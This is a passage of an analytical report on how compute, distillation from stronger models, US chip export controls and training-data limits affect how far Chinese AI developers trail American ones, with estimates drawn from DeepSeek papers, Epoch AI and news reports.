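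V3 contains some direct evidence for this. To satisfy the export rules of 2022, Nvidia had given the H800 slower connections between chips. Slow connections are a serious problem for a mixture-of-experts model, because the experts sit on different machines and tokens must travel between them. DeepSeek found that its H800s would spend about as much time communicating as calculating. It wrote software that does both at once, and it limited each token to experts on at most four machines. With faster connections, DeepSeek would have had less reason to do this work.

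Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, writing in The Wire China, reply that a shortage of compute also limits the experiments that lead to inventions. DeepSeek had built a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the export controls began, so it wasn't especially short of compute. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the embargo on advanced chips the company's main constraint. Lin and Heim add that if having less compute led to better ideas, small startups would lead the field. American companies face no embargo but also work on efficiency, as their smaller, cheaper models show.

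Both sides could be right, because scarcity can change what researchers work on without increasing how much they discover. A laboratory with slow connections between its chips will look for ways to send less data between them, while one with plenty of chips might use the same researchers to make a larger model work. The successful Chinese companies are also a biased sample, because a laboratory that had good ideas but too few chips to test them wouldn't appear in a list of innovations.

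It is even harder to tell whether the laboratories short of chips are ahead in efficiency because, as Hugging Face acknowledges, the designs of the best closed models are secret. OpenAI or Google may have found similar methods earlier and kept them private. If newer Chinese models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 owe their performance to original designs, that would count against the idea that followers merely copy. Showing that those designs closed the gap would also require knowing how much compute the leading American models used.

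The openness that Hugging Face praises also makes it harder for these inventions to pass Epoch AI's test. Once DeepSeek publishes a method, a company with ten times its compute can use it too. Rhodium Group expects frontier developers to use such methods to build more powerful models with the same budgets, rather than to buy fewer chips. DeepSeek would keep an advantage only if the method worked better in small runs than in large ones, or if its rivals were slow to adopt it.

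## Training on a stronger model's outputs

A company that doesn't know how a leading competitor trained its model can still use distillation, which means training its own model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique legitimate in itself. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

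### How a student learns from a teacher

The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model in training is called the student. The developer gathers prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and the teacher answers each one, ideally writing out its reasoning. The developer discards bad answers, such as those with the wrong final result, then trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, using the same loss as in pre-training. The student has usually finished pre-training by then, so it can already write and do some mathematics.

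Finding the same behaviour through reinforcement learning is much more wasteful. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in a hundred attempts. If it writes 16 answers to each question, as in GRPO, all 16 will be wrong about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶ = 0.85), and equal rewards give it nothing to learn from. Even when an answer is right, the model gets only a single reward for thousands of tokens, whereas a teacher's answer shows it a good next token at every step.

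DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* gives enough detail to estimate the saving. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. For about 600,000 of these, the reasoning examples, an intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers to each prompt, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. DeepSeek then trained six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the whole set for two or three passes.

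By the 6ND rule, this takes between 1.7 × 10²¹ and 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for a student with 32 billion parameters. That is at most about 2,000 chip-hours at the speed DeepSeek's chips reached while pre-training V3, or $4,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours.

### What DeepSeek's students learned

The table compares R1 with four Qwen models trained on its outputs, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

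| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
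| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The two 32-billion-parameter models are the most useful comparison. The one trained without a teacher ran for more than 10,000 steps and generated 512 answers at each, over five million in all. It still scored about 26 percentage points lower on AIME than the distilled model, which learned from only 800,000 examples.

Reinforcement learning was even less effective at producing the behaviour in smaller models. When DeepSeek tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model, the answers got longer and more repetitive without meaningful improvement on AIME. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% in another attempt. The distilled model of that size scored 55.5%, although it started from a newer mathematics model.

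These results are close to a best case for distillation. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, so it had all of R1's written reasoning and could select the best examples. A customer of a closed model may see only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning.

### Why the broader saving is smaller

Distillation helped much more with mathematics than with science. The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o on AIME and MATH but fell far behind it on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation from R1 cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It sees such a large difference between the two tests as a reason not to rely on either.

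For a broader measure, Epoch AI looks at Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. Epoch AI also considers OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distils from larger ones and which plausibly have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test knowledge.

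Fewer tokens and fewer parameters don't translate neatly into less compute. In what it calls a weak guess, Epoch AI estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, a fourfold saving would reduce the effective gap to 2.5-fold. If methods improve threefold and both developers' compute grows fourfold each year, the follower's lag would fall from 11 months to about four and a half.

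A student's size limits how much it can learn. Scores in the table fall steadily as the students shrink, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its broad set of abilities. Developers may also choose examples that resemble popular benchmarks, so that the student looks better in tests than it is in use.

A follower also needs its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that a model typically has to learn from its own trial and error on a large scale to reason well in many settings. DeepSeek trained its student models without reinforcement learning and expected that adding it would improve them substantially. It concluded that going beyond existing abilities may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

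### What American companies and agencies allege

In early 2025, soon after R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. But it says it did not intentionally include such answers in the final phase of pre-training. These statements don't cover post-training, where distillation usually takes place.

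The same month, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it accused Alibaba of conducting nearly 29 million more between April and June, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September its count of suspicious exchanges had reached nearly 200 million, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Some of that increase could come from better detection.

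The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student gained. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were each as long as an average R1 example, they would total 0.8 billion tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek used to train its own students. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's exchanges may have totaled 100 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions.

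Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it competes with the companies it accuses, and Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that it has consistently favoured export restrictions. People often cite the rapid progress of Chinese developers as evidence that those restrictions don't work. Anthropic replies that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It argues that this strengthens the case for controls, because taking capabilities at scale requires advanced chips.

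The claim about chips is doubtful for the distillation itself. Training a model like V3 once on 100 billion tokens of Claude's answers would take about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of V3's pre-training compute. A chip shortage would mainly limit the base model a distiller can train beforehand and the reinforcement learning it can do afterwards.

The US government made a stronger accusation in September 2026, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu), and describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also call DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million misleading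 because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original R1 or V3, though it might have contributed to later versions. The agencies serve a government that restricts chip sales to these same companies, so their account isn't a neutral check on Anthropic's.

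Moonshot disputes how much distillation mattered to its work. The advisory says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In July, before the advisory came out, Moonshot had told China's *National Business Daily* that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Moonshot has a reputation to protect, but both accounts could be at least partly true, since a company can redesign a model and also train it on another model's answers. Separating the two effects would require training K3 again without the disputed data.

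### What happens when access closes

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The figure counts tokens of Claude's written reasoning (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). The measurements are Anthropic's own, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company doesn't know how long the safeguards will hold up against new techniques.

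Even a cut of this size might leave a distiller with useful data. If a company had been collecting 100 billion tokens of reasoning, a 90% cut would leave 10 billion, more than twice what DeepSeek used for its student models. A 99% cut would leave one billion. How much a distiller loses depends on which examples it can still get and whether it can find another teacher model.

Unnamed sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that safeguards against distillation had slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot, though new limits on renting chips abroad were also threatening their schedules by then. One source said Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If that is right, a single company can't cut off a follower while its competitors offer models that are nearly as good.

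South Korea's SBS News reports an estimate from inside DeepSeek that a complete block would increase the company's lag behind the best American model from between three and six months to nine. The estimate comes from one unnamed source, so it deserves caution, but it is compatible with Epoch AI's guess. If methods improve threefold a year and both sides' compute grows fourfold, an extra three to six months of lag corresponds to a compute saving of about 1.9 to 3.5 times. ChinaTalk's estimate of about seven extra months would correspond to a saving of about four times, though it also covers other ways of following closely.

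Distillation weakens the link between a follower's own compute and what its model can do. A regulator who counts only the follower's chips will underestimate the model's capabilities, because the model also benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. But some developer has to train the teacher first. If the leaders had less compute, their models would improve more slowly and followers would have less to copy.

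The leader can also refuse access, but it loses revenue by doing so if it makes its money selling the model's answers. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic to block distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Keeping the best model for internal use or for a few chosen customers would protect it better but give up even more sales.

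Once a distilled model's weights are public, the company whose model it learned from can no longer withdraw access to the abilities it gained. Anthropic says that Zhipu drew on the hacking abilities of leading American models to build GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports that a US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. Anyone can now run it or train other models on its outputs, even if Anthropic restricts access to Claude.

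## How far behind developers with less compute are, and what chip restrictions changed

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips away from Chinese companies, which kept their researchers, their data and access to everything their rivals published. The restrictions are therefore a rough test of whether compute is the binding source of AI power. The test is imperfect because Chinese companies bought chips before the rules took hold, rented others abroad, smuggled some and made their own, and because nobody can observe how they would have done without the restrictions. Published estimates of how far behind Chinese developers are differ a good deal.

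### Four months, seven months or 3%

Epoch AI measures how long the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on its index, the ECI. The average lag was about three months up to October 2025 and has been four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the two countries' best models at 3% in October 2026, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

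The 3% comes from one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, just under 3% lower than the 83.4 scored by Anthropic's best model. But DeepSeek's model lost 14% more marks than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6). The percentage gap in scores shrinks as scores approach 100. If both models halved the marks they lose, it would fall to about 1.3%, even though DeepSeek's model would still lose 14% more marks. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, so the 3% reflects one strong release more than the general level of Chinese developers.

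A gap in points is also hard to convert into months. Epoch AI likens its 8-point gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress, close to ChinaTalk's estimate. The average lag may be shorter because the frontier advances in jumps. When a leader releases a much better model, the gap in points widens that day, but the lag in months grows gradually until the follower releases a better model.

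It is even harder to estimate how far behind a single model is. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). That puts K2.6 five to eight months behind. But Epoch AI's interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of it is level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released the same week. Some of this uncertainty probably affects all models alike and matters less when comparing two of them. Even so, the change in the lag from three months to four is too small to mean much.

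All these measures also go by release dates, which can hide part of a leader's real lead, as they probably did with o1.

### Too fast for better methods alone

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. By the catch-up formula, better methods and growth in the follower's own compute must together make up a factor of ten within the lag. The table shows what that means over a full year:

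| Lag | Combined yearly gain needed to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 10,000-fold |
| 4 months | 1,000-fold |
| 7 months | 52-fold |
| 11 months | 12-fold |

If methods improve threefold a year and compute grows fourfold, the combined gain is twelvefold a year. Replacing the threefold rate with MIRI's sixteenfold rate of catching up would raise the gain to 64-fold, still far short of 1,000-fold.

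Fourfold growth is also generous to the followers. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several leading Chinese models:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (updated version) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
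| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
| *For comparison:* GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |

Training compute grew 1.45-fold in the eight months between the updated R1 and Kimi K2.5, or about 1.7-fold a year. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max probably used about three times as much compute as the smaller Qwen model and scored slightly lower. If methods improve threefold and compute grows 1.7-fold each year, a follower would need about 17 months to close a tenfold gap.

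Imitation could explain much of the difference. If distillation cut the compute a follower needs to a quarter, the predicted lag would fall to about four and a half months if the follower's compute grows fourfold, or nearly seven months if it grows 1.7-fold. These predictions fit the measured lags well, but the fourfold reduction is a guess.

The real gap in compute could also be smaller than tenfold. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute, but Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's compute as speculative. If the combined gain were 12-fold a year and no developer imitated another, a four-month lag would imply a gap of only 2.3-fold. The measured lag may also be shorter than the true one if followers train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. We therefore can't tell from the lags how much each cause contributes.

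### Four years of changing rules

The controls kept changing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first on 7 October 2022. That rule covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It still allowed exports of Nvidia's H800, which had slower connections between chips.

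A year later BIS closed that loophole. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS replaced the connection speed test with one based on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its area. BIS also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from passing chips on to China. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. The stated aim, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, was to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry, so a persistent lag would count as success.

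The US then loosened some of its restrictions. In May 2025 BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, days before companies had to comply. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export rules. That summer the White House again let Nvidia sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed for that market. Within weeks Beijing was telling Chinese companies to avoid it, so by then China's own policy was causing some of the shortage.

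In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing exports of certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what the seller shipped to American customers, and required an outside laboratory to check each shipment (Federal Register, 2026).

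Until late 2026, the controls affected who could own advanced chips much more than who could use them, because Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as sales to China fell. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that TikTok's owner ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also said that Malaysia was building about three gigawatts of data centres, due within a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. That is roughly the capacity Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

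### The rule on rented chips

Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

The rule's official summary doesn't state the threshold, but the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts it at more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure Reuters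 also gave.

DeepSeek's published chip-hours give an idea of what a company could do with 750 chips. The table assumes that it uses them as efficiently as DeepSeek used its H800s, and it takes Epoch AI's compute estimates for the last two models:

| Training run | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|
| R1's reasoning stage | 8 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | 8 years |

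A company that stays below the threshold could still run many experiments and a good deal of post-training, but it couldn't train a new flagship model in a reasonable time. BIS adds together data centres that share work, so splitting one big run across linked sites wouldn't keep a company below the threshold. Renting a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected providers might, at least for experiments. A Chinese company also can't avoid the requirement by paying a foreign firm to do the training, because it also applies when someone else uses the chips to train or supply a model for that company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

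According to the official summary, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exemption doesn't cover systems with generative models. ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips to choose videos for TikTok, but not to train a chatbot.

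Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. That exemption applies only to this licence requirement, so it doesn't appear to let American-owned data centres abroad rent out more than the threshold to Chinese companies.

Data centres that already rented to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, which BIS will decide case by case. The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such sales.

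### The late models

On 26 November, a week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported (via The Business Times) that two Chinese developers expected delays. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but hadn't done so. One source said the rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to a person who knows its operations, Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, because capacity in China couldn't make up the difference. The same person expects Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027, a year after K3, so this is the same forecast as the 12-month gap.

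Doubling the time between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as good as planned. Suppose Moonshot is always four months behind on release day and makes no improvements between releases. With six months between releases, its lag grows from four months to ten and averages seven. With a year between releases, its lag grows from four months to 16 and averages ten.

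Reuters attributed all of this to unnamed people, and neither company had answered its questions. People inside a struggling company may prefer to blame Washington for a model that is late for other reasons. The rule can't explain much of GLM-5.5's delay, since Zhipu missed its date within days of the rule taking effect and existing providers still have until February to get licences. But suppliers may have reacted early. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and Moonshot reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

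The bigger difficulty is that new defences against distillation took hold at about the same time, and one of Reuters' sources partly blamed them for GLM-5.5's delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects these defences to hurt mainly post-training, and so the smaller updates between flagships, while the loss of rented chips hurts pre-training, and so the flagships themselves.

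Three days before the Reuters report, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, while GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, remained unfinished. By Chan's reasoning, that looks more like a shortage of compute than a shortage of Claude's answers, but the source blamed the distillation defences. Nobody can yet tell from one late model how much each contributed.

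### A slow constraint or a spur to Chinese chips

Export controls might take years to limit what a company can train, because it keeps the chips it already has and needs more only when it wants to train a bigger model. Chinese developers' training runs hardly grew from May 2025 to January 2026, as one would expect if they were running short of chips.

But they might have kept their models small for other reasons, such as running costs, and most have far less money than OpenAI regardless of the chip rules. Companies with plenty of chips fall behind too. Meta, which faces no embargo, scored 155.1 on the ECI with Muse Spark in April 2026, ahead of Kimi K2.6's 151.6 but behind GPT-5.5's 158.2.

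Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the 3% figure, thinks China's progress casts doubt on the controls. He attributes that progress to growing expertise and researchers' ability to adapt their models to Chinese hardware. On this view, the controls create a protected market for Huawei and give Chinese developers a reason to make its chips work.

Chinese hardware has improved, partly because its systems use more chips. In July 2025 Huawei showed CloudMatrix 384, which the research firm SemiAnalysis found better than Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 on some measures (Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*). Huawei's system links 384 chips and Nvidia's links 72, so Huawei can match Nvidia's total performance with chips that are each less than a fifth as powerful. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* notes that China has spare electricity,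 which makes this approach more practical there, but that Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia.

Long training runs also strain a new system more than short tests do. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). More than a year later the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long runs. If Moonshot's forecast is right, Chinese chips can't yet replace the Nvidia chips it rents. That counts against the idea that the controls have already become self-defeating, though they could still become so in a few years.

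Smuggling weakens the controls, but it is hard to estimate by how much. Mint reported in mid-2025 that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered China since April. At an assumed $50,000 each, that would be 20,000 chips, almost ten times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. But they probably went to many different buyers, and training a flagship model requires thousands of chips in one place.

Chan expects the gap with the best American models to widen in the near term, but expects Chinese AI to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. Comparing Chinese companies with each other may be a better test of what limits them than looking at the national average. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If rented compute is the limit, Moonshot and Alibaba should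 slow down more than DeepSeek during 2027. If losing access to Claude matters more, the companies that relied most on distillation should slow down most. How much the companies differ will depend partly on how many licences BIS grants.

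## Training data as a rival constraint

A developer that gets more chips also needs more data to train on. If the supply of useful data stops growing, extra compute has to go into larger models or more passes over the same text, and both bring smaller and smaller gains.

### More compute with the same text

In Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a developer who can't add text can't reduce the B/D^β term of the loss, however large the model becomes. The table uses the corrected constants to compare two developers who start from Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. One adds text as the model grows, and the other has no more to add.

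| Predicted loss | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text grows with the model | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.886 | 1.817 |
| Text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.974 | 1.929 | 1.909 | 1.892 |

The shortage of training text hardly matters at first, because a larger model makes up for most of the missing text. But a developer with enough new text needs only about 60 times the compute used to train Chinchilla to match what the developer short of text could achieve with unlimited compute.

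Developers can also train on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* estimates what this is worth:

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes over them, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant 15 comes from experiments. By this formula, four passes over a text are as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much. In one test, a model trained on 44 billion tokens for four passes ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained on 178 billion different tokens for one pass.

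The formula assumes that extra passes never do harm, which is too optimistic. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared small models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 87–102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. With half a billion different tokens, predicted loss was lowest for a 164-million-parameter model trained for 5.3 passes. Using more compute than that raised the predicted loss.

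A better training method can put off that point. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens. With the usual method, the larger models memorised the text and got worse at predicting anything else. To prevent this, they used much stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to do equally well. A developer with plenty of chips can therefore partly make up for a lack of text, though nobody has shown that the saving is as large for frontier models.

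### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known forecast of when public text will run out. Its first version expected high-quality text to run out in 2026, according to Fortune (2024). The 2024 revision multiplied the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index by the average amount of text on a page, which gave about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. It estimated that 10–40% of web text was good enough to use and that training on it repeatedly would make it three to five times as useful, for an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

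The largest training datasets were growing about 2.4-fold a year, so developers would use all of this text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. They would run out about a year earlier if they trained smaller models, which are cheaper to run, on more text.

Elon Musk has said that AI companies have exhausted all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has said the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes both claims.

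The available figures for training runs don't suggest that public text has run out either. In the forecast, the text runs out when a single training run reaches about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about 750 times smaller, and a run of that size would need about 15 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock. Developers may have used much more in 2026 without disclosing it.

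Good text in a particular language or field can still be scarce. After filtering, one large web collection has only around 100 million tokens each in Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. Extra chips do little to help a developer who wants to train a model mainly on one of these languages. The web also contains few complete records of how people do office work, which developers now want their models to do.

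### Private data and who owns it

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of text. Using all of it would delay the shortage of training text by only about a year and a half, because demand grows quickly. It would also violate users' privacy. Much of the text is low quality, and no single company owns all of it.

Owning such a platform might still give a company an advantage, though Meta, which owns several of the largest, trailed OpenAI on the ECI in April 2026. This is only weak evidence that private text matters little, because outsiders don't know how much of it Meta uses for training.

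Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that AI developers in China buy records of people using software, paying 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a single record of user behaviour and up to about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. The prices offered by DeepSeek and other developers tempted the founder of one profitable app company. A friend at DeepSeek had advised him to stop making products and sell data instead. At these prices, 10,000 behaviour records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan, so most small developers could not afford a large collection.

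Money can't buy training data if the owner refuses to sell. In an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain describe partnerships that probably help developers train models to use particular products, such as Anthropic's with the biology software company Benchling and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe. Amazon, by contrast, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

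### Tasks written by experts

Reinforcement learning requires tasks whose results can be scored reliably. The model attempts these tasks in an environment, which is a simulated setting such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. For example, the model might have to make a table of revenue by region, which a grader then compares with a correct one.

Barber and Denain asked 18 people in the industry about prices. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a detailed copy of a product like Slack can cost about $300,000. Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimates that training on one task takes about $2,400 of compute. A badly designed $200 task can therefore waste far more money in compute than it cost to buy.

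The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. But the venture capital firm Wing VC, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, estimated Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If tasks cost $1,000 each, $1 billion would buy a million of them, and training on them would take another $2.4 billion of compute. OpenAI's projected research and training compute for 2026 was about $19 billion.

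The suppliers have grown quickly. Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 (Dataconomy, 2025). In November 2026 Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to write and grade tasks, raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026). Its chief executive says developers want three to four times as much work as Mercor can supply (Dagens PS, *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*). He has an interest in saying so, but Barber and Denain's interviewees also found it hard to expand without losing quality. They had less trouble finding experts than managing them and checking their work.

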